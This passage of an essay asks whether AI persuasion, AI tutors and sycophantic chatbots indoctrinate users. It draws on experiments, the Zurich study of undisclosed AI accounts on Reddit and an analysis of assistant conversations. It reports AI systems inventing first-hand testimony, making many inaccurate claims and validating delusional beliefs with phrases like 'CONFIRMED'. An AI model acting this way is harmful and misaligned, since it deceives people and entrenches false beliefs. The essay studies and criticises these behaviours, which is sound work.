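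The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers cut its replies from nearly 300 words to about 55 and made it take a minute and a half over each. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the length and speed of its replies also changed, this result does not show that the drop in claims alone erased the lead. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%.

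The same experiments offer little support for the other channels. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Sounding certain does not explain the AI's lead either, since the AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the humans did. But these conversations were between strangers, and most lasted no more than 15 minutes. Flattery from a companion app someone has talked to every day for a year might work differently.

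People's own accounts of what moved them are weak evidence of how an AI persuaded them. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against a control group. Participants rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including questions about tactics its prompt had not mentioned. The researchers suspect that people who feel convinced give high ratings on every question.

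Outside the laboratory, persuasive AI systems have relied heavily on authority. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model picked the best one. Some replies drew on guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The moderators learned of this only after the accounts had finished posting. Reddit then banned the accounts, and the moderators released the comments.

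Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of these comments, and checked samples by hand. Three-quarters of the comments cited an outside authority such as a law or a report, and 65% included claims of first-hand experience. In one, the account falsely said it worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Such testimony looks like evidence, and a reader has no way to find out that it is invented.

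The accounts disagreed with or corrected the user in 93% of comments, and conceded or agreed with something in 73%. Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for mental shortcuts in the comments. The most common, found in 44% of them, was treating a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. Confirmation bias, which their abstract lists first, came fifth at 24%. The accounts persuaded some people, who gave them the forum's mark for a changed opinion, but the analysis does not link those marks to particular tactics, so it does not show which tactics worked.

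There is less evidence on framing. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked three models for propaganda and got plenty of name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. They measured the writing rather than its effect on readers, and they left out repetition because their detector works on one sentence at a time. The Hackenburg experiments can't show how much omission contributes, because every persuader in them argued for one side. The evidence is weakest on framing, omission and repetition, which a tutor that teaches the same pupil all year has the most opportunity to use.

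### When the user cannot check the claims

Suppose an AI makes 37 claims about the voting age to a pupil in 15 minutes, and nearly a third are false. Each claim would support the AI's conclusion if it were true. The pupil reads and understands them, and changes her mind. It is not obvious whether the AI has given her reasons.

One can argue that it has. People take most facts on trust, and nobody accuses an encyclopaedia of indoctrination because it contains a mistake. Like a reader of an encyclopaedia, the pupil considered what she was told and drew a sensible conclusion from it.

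But she had no real chance to assess the claims. Checking them at a minute each would take longer than the conversation. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones unaided. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

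Whether an AI that persuades by making more claims passes the method test depends on why more claims persuade better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little weight. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters most to the listener. Or people may treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The first two explanations allow for the listener's judgement. In the third, the listener relies on a shortcut that works tolerably well with human advocates, who usually struggle to find 37 points in favour of a bad idea, but fails with an AI that can produce 37 points for either side in seconds.

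The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect faded at least as much. So although one might expect an effect to fade quickly when people accept claims without much thought, the fading here doesn't suggest that people thought less about the AI's claims than about the humans'.

An experiment on a task with right answers suggests that an AI's explanations can work like endorsements. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make judgements such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw its written explanation. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not make their judgements more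 accurate. If people had been weighing the explanations as reasons, we would hope that the bad ones would put them off.

These findings suggest a counterfactual test: would the user have changed her view as much if the claims had been false or irrelevant? If so, their content had little to do with the change, and the AI got around her judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to testing this in 2025, when they told one model to use made-up information. It persuaded people about as well as the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so this was a weak test. The later finding that true and false claims were associated with about equal persuasion is stronger evidence, although it is only a correlation.

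The test is less reliable when a pupil simply trusts her teacher. If a physics teacher misstates the speed of sound, the pupil will believe the wrong figure as firmly as she would have believed the right one, even though the teacher has not bypassed her reasoning. Testing with irrelevant facts is fairer, because a pupil can often judge from the conversation alone whether a fact bears on the question. An experimenter could replace half of the AI's claims with true but irrelevant facts about elections, keep the length the same, and see whether opinions shift as much.

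The test also clears some tutors that it should catch. A tutor might give ten true and relevant facts and leave out the best objection. It would pass because the pupil would have changed her view less if the facts had been irrelevant, even though its choice of facts determined her conclusion. Arguments that shield a belief from objections also pass, provided they helped to persuade her in the first place. The test is also hard to apply to any one person, since nobody can rerun her conversation with different claims, and experiments can only compare groups.

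It is reasonable to trust the physics teacher because she is usually right and tries to be. A system that chooses its replies for their predicted effect on opinion, and gets nearly a third of its facts wrong, does not deserve the same trust, but the pupil sees confident sentences from both. The developer can measure the error rate and knows what the training rewarded. Whether the AI gave the pupil reasons therefore depends partly on facts that are not in any transcript of the conversation. The pupil would depend much less on those facts if the tutor made three claims, said where each came from and waited for her to answer.

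## The outcome test: does the user end up closed-minded?

A tutor passes the outcome test if its pupil would still consider a good objection and drop her belief on hearing a better argument, and fails if she wouldn't, however good or bad the tutor's own arguments were.

### Closed-minded belief

The test depends on what closed-mindedness means, and philosophers describe it in slightly different ways. *Ideological Indoctrination and Teacher Education* (Hare, 2007) describes students who can no longer assess an idea and are locked into it. A teacher can cause this by discouraging objections. It can also happen without anyone imposing a view, when an idea has become part of what the philosopher Karl Popper called uncritical common sense and nobody thinks to question it. An AI tutor could easily cause closed-mindedness in this second way. If hardly anyone in its training text questions an idea,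 the tutor may never mention an objection, and a pupil who has never heard one will not think to ask for one.

Battaly (2018) defines closed-mindedness as an "unwillingness or inability" to engage seriously with relevant options. Her example is Paul, who stops listening when a conversation turns to educating prisoners and scrolls past an article in favour of helping them return to society. Paul understands that these ideas compete with his own, and he rejects them because they seem silly. He is unwilling to assess the alternatives, unlike Hare's students, who are unable to. A school checking for closed-mindedness would have to look for both, since someone like Paul might write a good exam answer on prison education and still ignore the subject.

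Both accounts distinguish closed-mindedness from certainty. A pupil who is almost certain that 16-year-olds should vote may still listen carefully to anyone who disagrees, while one who is only mildly in favour may refuse to discuss it.

### How a belief becomes insulated

According to Ranalli's *Closed-Minded Belief and Indoctrination*, the warning that insulates a belief may be moral (only a bad person would consider the alternatives) or epistemic (only an irrational person would).

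Suppose a tutor tells a class that the voting age should be 16, and adds that it is insulting to ask whether young people are mature enough. A pupil later comes across a study of how teenagers make decisions. She might have read it and become a little less sure, but the tutor's warning gives her a reason not to read it. The study even seems to confirm that opponents of the change insult young people, because it examines whether teenagers are mature enough. An epistemic warning works the same way. If the tutor says that nobody who knows the research still disputes the claim, the pupil can dismiss anyone who disputes it as ignorant of the research.

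The campaign tutor's stock replies each deal with one objection, and a pupil may eventually hear one that they do not cover. A warning is more powerful because it covers every objection, including those its author never thought of. Big Think's *The philosophy of indoctrination and how to fix it* quotes Ranalli comparing this to a "defence mechanism", and describes people who treat contrary evidence as enemy propaganda or a test of faith. Such people may be clever and well educated.

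Ranalli's account requires both the warning and the closed-mindedness, so it is narrower than a test of the pupil alone. It doesn't require the belief to be false or ideological, or the teacher to behave unethically or bypass anyone's reasoning, so a teacher can indoctrinate pupils into liberal democracy as well as fascism. An auditor could search a tutor's transcripts for these warnings, then study its pupils to see whether the warnings had made them closed-minded.

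### Two objections

The outcome test is attractive for AI because nobody has to decide whether a language model has intentions, or whether making a large number of claims counts as giving reasons. In principle, researchers can go back to the users with a good objection and see how they respond, although that takes careful measurement. Ranalli (2025), in *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, includes technological systems among the sources of indoctrination and says that it can happen "by accident or by design".

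One objection is that some closed-mindedness seems harmless, as when pupils refuse to take a flat Earth seriously. Ranalli once allowed for harmless indoctrination of this sort, but in the 2025 book he argues that indoctrination is always harmful, because it disrespects people as thinkers even when what they believe is true. A simpler answer is that these pupils may not be closed-minded. Closed-mindedness means ignoring *relevant* challenges, and on one view a challenge is relevant only if it is objectively likely to be true, which rules out a flat Earth. On the rival view, a challenge is relevant if the pupil has good reason to think it likely, so a child whose trusted uncle is a flat-earther might need a proper answer.

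The other objection is that a pupil may become closed-minded for reasons that have nothing to do with her teacher. On Ranalli's account, the teacher of Fred, the asteroid dogmatist, did not indoctrinate him, because her lesson included no warning against other explanations. With AI, a developer can answer the objection more generally by randomly assigning thousands of users to two versions of a tutor. The two groups will then have similar parents, friends and temperaments on average, so if one group ends up more closed-minded, the tutor is the likely cause. This does not show which pupils the tutor affected, but it is far better evidence than anyone could get about a single teacher.

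### Experiments on sycophancy

The tests give different results for sycophancy, as they did for the flattering tutor. Sycophancy promotes no doctrine, and perhaps nobody meant to fix anyone's views, but it replaces reasons with praise. Its result on the outcome test depends on how the agreement affects people, which several groups of researchers have tested in experiments.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total. Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a third in the version published in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405. They first measured how often 11 models take the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. The members had blamed the writer in all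 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the first experiment, half got a warm, human-sounding reply and the rest got a machine-like one. In the second, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply, although AI had written every reply. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Afterwards everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with a sycophantic AI than with a disapproving one.

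| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm opinions. Even then, they felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make repairs. When they wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

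Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly affected these judgements. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. This suggests that reminding users they are talking to a machine would not protect them.

These results show that sycophancy affects people's judgement, but not that it makes people closed-minded. Nobody gave the participants a good argument for the other side afterwards to see whether they would listen. Cheng and colleagues also compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies that made people doubt themselves. They had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

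Becoming surer can even be a sensible response. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If you thought an impartial adviser had looked at your quarrel and taken your side, you would have some reason to feel more confident. Your mistake would be about the adviser, and you might well think again if you learned that it takes everybody's side. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a modelling study of an extreme case, an "Ideal Bayesian", who is an imaginary reasoner who always updates her beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. The study found that a sycophantic AI could still lead her into a spiral of false confidence. She is badly misled but not closed-minded, because better evidence would still change her mind.

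Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied politics, which is closer to the usual subject of indoctrination, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed made them less extreme and less certain. The paper was still a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

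Rathje and colleagues also found that the validation in sycophantic conversations explained why people enjoyed them, and the one-sided presentation of facts why their attitudes hardened. So a developer that removed the compliments but kept the selective facts might make its chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer. The finding also supplies some of the evidence on omission that the large persuasion experiments could not provide.

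The disagreeing chatbots in these experiments made people less certain, so people's beliefs still responded to challenges. But people also saw those chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. That may be the beginning of insulation, since critics are easier to dismiss if they seem biased. A better test of closed-mindedness would give people weeks of agreement before introducing a chatbot that disagreed.

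All of this evidence comes from adults. In *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, Sparks (2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, one of Cheng's co-authors, who expects the implications to be more serious for children and teenagers. A third-grade teacher in Queens told Sparks that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to solve problems among themselves. One teacher's impression is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run the experiments with pupils.

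### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often an AI distorts people's beliefs in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such distortion in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They studied *disempowerment*, meaning that a person's beliefs are inaccurate, or that her value judgements or actions do not fit her own values.

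To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. For beliefs, it rated "reality distortion potential" on a four-level scale.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets a small error pass, such as a wrong statistic |
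| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or makes information up |

These levels describe the AI's replies rather than the user's state of mind. The severe level appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the AI distorted beliefs by agreeing with people, and outright invention was rare.

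In the worst conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The AI answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. Users came back with larger claims, and the AI confirmed those too. Some ended up treating everything that happened as a further sign of the conspiracy, so no evidence could count against their theories. This is close to insulation as Ranalli describes it, except that the user usually brought the theory to the conversation.

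The researchers then checked the moderate and severe conversations for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the idea. They found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because many people never tell the assistant what they came to believe. That is plausible, but false positives also matter when such cases are so rare. If the procedure wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 4,000, those mistakes would make up about half of the total. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is not a demanding standard on a scale with only four levels. The researchers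 warn against treating the rates as precise.

The bigger gap is that the study looked at each conversation in isolation, so it cannot show what happened afterwards. One user might tell her sister about the conspiracy that evening and drop the idea. Another might hear a careful objection from her sister and decide that her sister is part of the conspiracy. Only the second user is closed-minded, but their transcripts could be identical. The study also counts false beliefs, which a user may give up as soon as a friend corrects her, so the count doesn't measure closed-mindedness.

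Developers also can't rely on users to complain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, approval was higher than average for those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will favour and helps to train the assistant. They used it to choose among as many as 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so training on such a model would not reliably remove the problem.

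### Does agreement count as indoctrination?

On Ranalli's account, an AI that only tells a pupil she is right does not indoctrinate her, because it does not warn her against listening to anyone else. If it adds that her critics are jealous or stupid, it does give that warning, and it may indoctrinate her into her own opinion. As on Taylor's account, it does not seem to matter much that she held the opinion first. A preacher who stops a wavering congregation from listening to criticism has surely done something similar to one who converts people.

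*Indoctrination, Insulation, and Closed-Minded Belief* (2023), an undergraduate thesis, would widen Ranalli's account to cover more flattery. It argues that one belief can insulate another from doubt for any reason, not only by making doubt seem irrational or immoral. For example, a pupil whose tutor keeps calling her view unusually mature may avoid objections to it because she likes feeling mature. The wider account makes sense of how flattery could close someone's mind, but it risks counting doting grandparents as indoctrinators unless indoctrination also requires that the person flattered actually becomes closed-minded.

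"Entrenchment" is probably a better word than "indoctrination" for most sycophancy. The AI makes a user surer of what she already thought, but she would still listen to the other side if she heard it. The experiments by Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues support this description. The persecution cases look more like indoctrination, although someone would have to speak to those users again to be sure. The distinction matters in practice because an indoctrinated user will dismiss the good counterargument that an entrenched user needs.

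Entrenchment could still become something worse if the user stops hearing counterarguments. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*) ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, and found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. They suggest that an AI's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family, who are the people most likely to tell them they are wrong. A user who turns to them less often may rarely hear an objection, even if still willing to listen to one.

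## The case that indoctrination is the wrong charge

If "entrenchment" describes most sycophancy better than "indoctrination" does, other words may also be better for AI's other effects on people's beliefs. Sceptics can argue that the concept of indoctrination has been of little use even in schools, that an AI's users are not its pupils, and that other concepts describe the wrong more accurately.

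### A century of debate about schools

Lang (2009), in *The DDI, ESK, and ME*, reviewed a hundred years of argument about indoctrination and found no recorded case in which the standard understanding of the term had led anyone to identify a particular indoctrinator or had changed how that person taught. In a footnote, Lang concedes that people have probably made such charges, but he found none that changed educational policy. He also thought the debate had gone in a circle. In 1964 John Wilson wrote that teachers avoid indoctrination by teaching rational beliefs. Forty years later Michael Hand wrote that teaching pupils to believe something without decisive evidence is indoctrinatory, which is nearly the same claim.

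The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Lang was reading philosophers, who rarely follow events in particular schools, and head teachers who tell a colleague to stop bullying pupils into a belief don't usually publish papers about it. The UK Supreme Court has since found indoctrination in the Belfast case, but it applied a standard from human rights law, so the ruling is little evidence that the philosophers' work was useful.

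Lang objects to the philosophers' ideal of a believer who settles questions impartially for herself. He quotes Siegel's description of an indoctrinated person as "the prisoner of my convictions", unable to change them even for good reasons. Drawing on the feminist philosopher Lorraine Code, Lang argues that the ideal ignores how much everyone relies on what other people tell them. This is a fair objection to an ideal of self-sufficiency, but the tests for indoctrination do not require self-sufficiency. Siegel distinguishes a person who has no reasons for a belief from one who would not change it if given good reasons. A pupil who trusts an AI's account of the history of the voting age is not indoctrinated if she would change her mind on seeing a mistake in it.

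A more common complaint is that "indoctrination" only expresses disapproval. The Heritage Foundation's *Liberal Education's Antidote to Indoctrination* lists critics who accuse classical charter schools of indoctrinating pupils with Christian nationalism, and others who accuse homeschooling parents of indoctrinating their children. *Against “Indoctrination”* (2018), a short blog post, proposes that philosophers of education retire the word because each political side uses it so readily and uncharitably against the other.

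The University of the West Indies course notes answer that people don't call everything they dislike indoctrination. A teacher who beats her pupils does wrong, but nobody calls it indoctrination. The notes suggest that the two sides in a dispute about indoctrination may mean the same thing by the word but apply it differently, because they disagree about how to assess a moral or religious claim properly. That would explain why accusations of indoctrination rarely settle anything, even though they aren't meaningless.

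Pavel's objection on the Blog of the APA is harder to answer. Pavel thinks that arguing about indoctrination lets people avoid the real question of what schools should teach. A teacher in Idaho put up a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here", with drawings of raised hands in different skin tones, and her superiors called it partisan and told her to remove it. Pavel asks what it would mean for second graders to believe the sign open-mindedly, ready to revise their view if contrary evidence appeared. Students in a college course on political philosophy cannot judge whether the professor was right to treat Rousseau and Kant as the important authors, since that would take years of study.

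An AI company is in the same position as the professor. If a student asks which political philosophers matter, an assistant has to name some and leave out others, and none of the four tests can determine which. But telling the student it would be foolish to read anyone else could still count as indoctrination under the tests.

### Accusations from the right and the left

The left and the right each warn that the other could use AI to indoctrinate children, as they do about schools. In The American Mind's *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, conservative writers warn that educational AI built and run by the left could lead to "large-scale indoctrination of children". They expect this to happen gradually, through word choice, emphasis and omission. In Truthout's *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control*, a postdoctoral researcher in the California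 State University system fears indoctrination from the right. In the essay's imagined 2030, a pupil asks her AI instructor about critical race theory. The instructor first refuses to discuss a banned idea, then calls it a dangerous Marxist ideology.

Both essays depend on the argument that a government or company can control a few AI systems much more easily than it can control thousands of teachers, who can refuse. The argument is plausible whoever is in power.

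A similar dispute has arisen over federal policy. An executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The Brennan Center (2025) replied that the order would promote censorship and make AI less trustworthy.

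Some critics use the word "indoctrination" very broadly. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, asks whether chatbots are the newest form of indoctrination. Its main examples are a student who died of an overdose after a chatbot advised him on combining drugs, and a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Both deaths are graver than most indoctrination, but neither example involves a belief that anyone had shielded from evidence.

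The remedy proposed in The American Mind is to ask every widely used model a fixed set of questions each year, such as how many genders there are, so that parents can see whether the answers fit their values. This would check only the content of the answers, so it would miss a tutor that gives exactly the answer a family wants but also teaches the child to despise anyone who disagrees.

### Users and pupils

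Even if the concept of indoctrination works in schools, it may not suit a general assistant. People usually think of an indoctrinator as an adult with authority over a child who has to be there. A sceptic can say that most users of an assistant are adults who choose what to ask and can close the window or look elsewhere. Newspaper readers have similar freedoms, and people usually call a slanted newspaper biased, not indoctrinating.

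However, many users are minors. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew study in which nearly two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots and three in ten used them daily. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Being an adult also gives only limited protection, since the participants whose political opinions shifted in the large persuasion experiments were adults. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes researchers' argument that manipulative design can influence people who are fully aware they are talking to an AI.

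Asking the questions gives a user only partial control. She may choose the voting age as the subject, but she does not choose which facts come first or which objections the reply leaves out. With a tutor that her school assigns, she may not even choose the subject. An assistant that remembers her earlier conversations can also tailor its answers to opinions she expressed months ago. Since personal information added little in the persuasion experiments, memory may matter more because it discourages her from switching to a new assistant, which would have no information about her. The American Mind's proposal to let parents inspect and delete what a model has stored about their child would at least show families what information the assistant is using.

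Leaving is hardest when a school has chosen the system. In November 2026, students, teachers and parents protested outside a Google office in Chicago. They objected to a policy that, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026), denied schools Google Search unless they also enabled features such as Gemini, the company's AI. Parents from eight states then sued to have Gemini removed from Google's education products. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers asked two federal agencies to investigate whether Google had pressured schools to adopt AI. If these allegations are true, neither a pupil nor her school could easily leave.

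A pupil who is free to leave the system may still find that she can't do without it. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, Keith (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator wrote to Google in October 2026, concerned that children were becoming dependent on AI for schoolwork and emotional support. The Belfast ruling also showed that a right to leave does not settle the matter.

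Other sources help only people who consult them. Kreuder (2025), in *Grok, Is This True?*, notes that users of the social network X routinely ask its chatbot, Grok, to check other people's posts. He cites an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less mental activity, and remembered less of what they had written, than people who wrote without one. Kreuder fears that people will start using AI for convenience, lose the ability to do their own research, and then need it. The study tested essay writing rather than fact-checking, so it does not show that much. A second AI may also not be an independent source. The American Mind points out that most educational AI products run on the well-known general models, so a pupil who checks her tutor against an assistant may be asking the same model twice.

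The differences between users and pupils matter a good deal for an adult who consults an assistant alongside newspapers and friends, but very little for a 14-year-old whose school has assigned an AI tutor. An adult who has taken every question to one assistant for years is somewhere in between, because nobody made her rely on it, but she depends on it much as a pupil depends on a teacher.

### Other names for the wrong

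Several philosophers have described what is wrong with AI influence without mentioning indoctrination, and their concepts apply to adults as easily as to children.

Kreuder argues that a chatbot's owner dominates its users even if the owner never misuses its power over them. He asks us to imagine a rich but vengeful uncle who pays for your medical degree. Even if he never withdraws the money, you are less free because your future depends on his whims. Grok began praising Hitler after its maker, xAI, changed a few lines of its instructions, and Kreuder takes this as evidence of how much power owners have over anyone who relies on a chatbot. Domination explains why someone might object to relying on a perfectly honest assistant, which passes all four tests for indoctrination. But the objection applies equally to an honest tutor and to the campaign tutor, so it doesn't help a school choose between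 them.

Marchegiani (2024) argues in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* that the wrong is a false belief about who is speaking. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge thinking it goes to Oxford is not doing what she meant to do. Similarly, a user who mistakes a company's chatbot for a human employee may be patient with it, and tell it about herself, out of consideration for a person who does not exist. Marchegiani cites a sales experiment in which purchases fell by 80% when customers knew they were dealing with a machine.

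She is writing about AI that passes for human, as the undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView did. Her argument could extend to a tutor with a human name and an affectionate manner if a pupil comes to believe that the tutor cares about them. It doesn't cover a pupil who has no such illusion and still absorbs the tutor's politics.

In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) is concerned with people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. His example is Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that science does not support what they taught her. She is free to change her mind, but AI can make this harder in three ways, only the first of which requires anyone to intend that effect. Someone may use AI to target her with propaganda. Social media may show her only people who agree with her. Or an AI may readily supply a statistical correlation between skin colour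 and success, which she takes as confirmation of what she was taught, although a correlation does not establish a cause.

In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, Rini (2023) worries that obedient chatbots will weaken our self-control. She thinks people learn to govern themselves by reasons partly through dealing with others who can make demands in return. Chatbots seem like people but do what we tell them, which tempts us to behave like petty dictators. She suggests treating them as if they were autonomous persons, even though she thinks they have no minds. Her argument is a prediction about the coming decades, and it concerns users' character more than any particular belief.

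### What the other concepts leave out

Suppose a health tutor correctly tells a class that a certain antibiotic cures a certain infection, but adds that only cranks question it. Years later the bacteria have become resistant, and a former pupil dismisses the news as the work of cranks. The tutor had already done the pupil some harm on the day of the lesson, even though everything she believed about the drug was correct at the time.

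On Marchegiani's account, there is nothing wrong with that lesson, because the pupil knew she was talking to a machine. Domination doesn't distinguish it from other lessons either, since the tutor's owner had just as much power over classes that never heard the remark about cranks. Rini's account does not apply, because nobody was giving the tutor orders.

Coeckelbergh's account applies because the pupil now finds it harder to revise her belief. It also covers many people whose minds closed without anyone manipulating them, such as a user of the leaning assistant who adopted its accidental view on the voting age and now ignores objections. But the account is broad enough to include someone who would gladly change her mind and has never come across the evidence. She needs information, whereas the antibiotic pupil would dismiss it.

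Coeckelbergh borrows a similar distinction from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In an *epistemic bubble*, other voices are missing, while in an *echo chamber*, people have learned to distrust them. But an echo chamber is a social structure, and one pupil alone with a tutor is hardly that. To call something indoctrination is also to identify teaching as the cause. People can lose control of their beliefs through advertising or their friends, but we have a particular complaint against someone we relied on to teach us, and we expect them to put it right.

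A sceptic could accept all this and still think that indoctrination gets too much attention. Ed Brandon, who wrote the University of the West Indies notes, compares indoctrination to pulling the wires off a car's spark plugs. Schooling that never encourages pupils to think is more like failing to press the accelerator. The car stalls either way, and Brandon suspects that neglect is the more important fault because it is so much more common. An AI tutor that supplies every answer might leave a pupil unable to weigh an argument even if it never closes her mind about anything, and a school that checked the tutor only for indoctrination would miss this problem.

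## Correcting false beliefs when the correction is true

Suppose a pupil believes that planes spray chemicals to control people's behaviour, and an AI tutor persuades her that the white trails behind them are mostly ice. Many people would say that this can't be indoctrination, however the tutor persuaded her, because her new belief is true and indoctrination means instilling dubious doctrine.

### The content test

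This is the idea behind the content test, which explains why accusations of indoctrination are common in religion and politics and rare in chemistry. It also answers McGucken's comparison of teaching religion with teaching the multiplication table. Nobody can prove a religion, as anyone can prove the table, to the satisfaction of every sane and sensible person, which was Wilson's measure.

The test would be convenient for an AI company, which could list settled facts and let its tutor teach them by any method. But most of the writers discussed so far define indoctrination without it. Snook looks at the teacher's intention, while Casement, Callan and Arena, Beddor and Taylor look mainly at the effect on the learner's mind.

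A lesson can have dubious content without indoctrinating anyone. For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated it as settled that stress caused most stomach ulcers, although nobody had proved it. A pupil who learned this at school and gave it up when she heard about the bacterium responsible was misinformed but not closed-minded. A lesson can also indoctrinate when its content is good. The health tutor was right about the antibiotic at the time, but it taught the class that anyone who doubted the drug was a crank.

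Someone also has to decide what is settled, and for an AI tutor that is usually the developer. Wilson's standard of the sane and sensible person doesn't help much in a dispute, because each side thinks the other isn't being sensible. Hand requires decisive evidence, but someone still has to judge when the evidence is decisive.

Under the other tests, teaching the truth can be indoctrination. A developer who wants pupils to believe that vaccines work regardless of the evidence they meet has the intention Snook described, even though the belief is true. A tutor that flatters pupils into the same belief fails the method test. A true belief can also fail the outcome test, though Ranalli once thought this might be harmless.

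### A true belief produced by pressure

Whether a claim is true and how an AI gets someone to believe it are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | The AI gives reasons | The AI applies pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | A tutor explains why trails form in cold, damp air, and discusses the pupil's photographs of them | A tutor says that only gullible people believe in chemtrails, and repeats this whenever the pupil asks a question, until she gives in |
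| **The claim is false** | A tutor with an outdated textbook explains the studies linking ulcers to stress, and says where to find them | A companion app tells a lonely user that chemtrails are real and that a true friend would believe it |

The mocking tutor is the hardest case to judge. Hardly anyone would object to the tutor that explains the trails, or defend the companion app. The tutor with the outdated textbook has misled its pupil, but it has also told her where to look, so she may well discover the mistake.

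One can defend using mockery to correct false beliefs by pointing to its results, since false beliefs sometimes do serious damage. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* recounts that in 2020 the theory that 5G towers were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America. If mockery would have stopped an arsonist, the fact that it bypassed his reason seems a minor objection.

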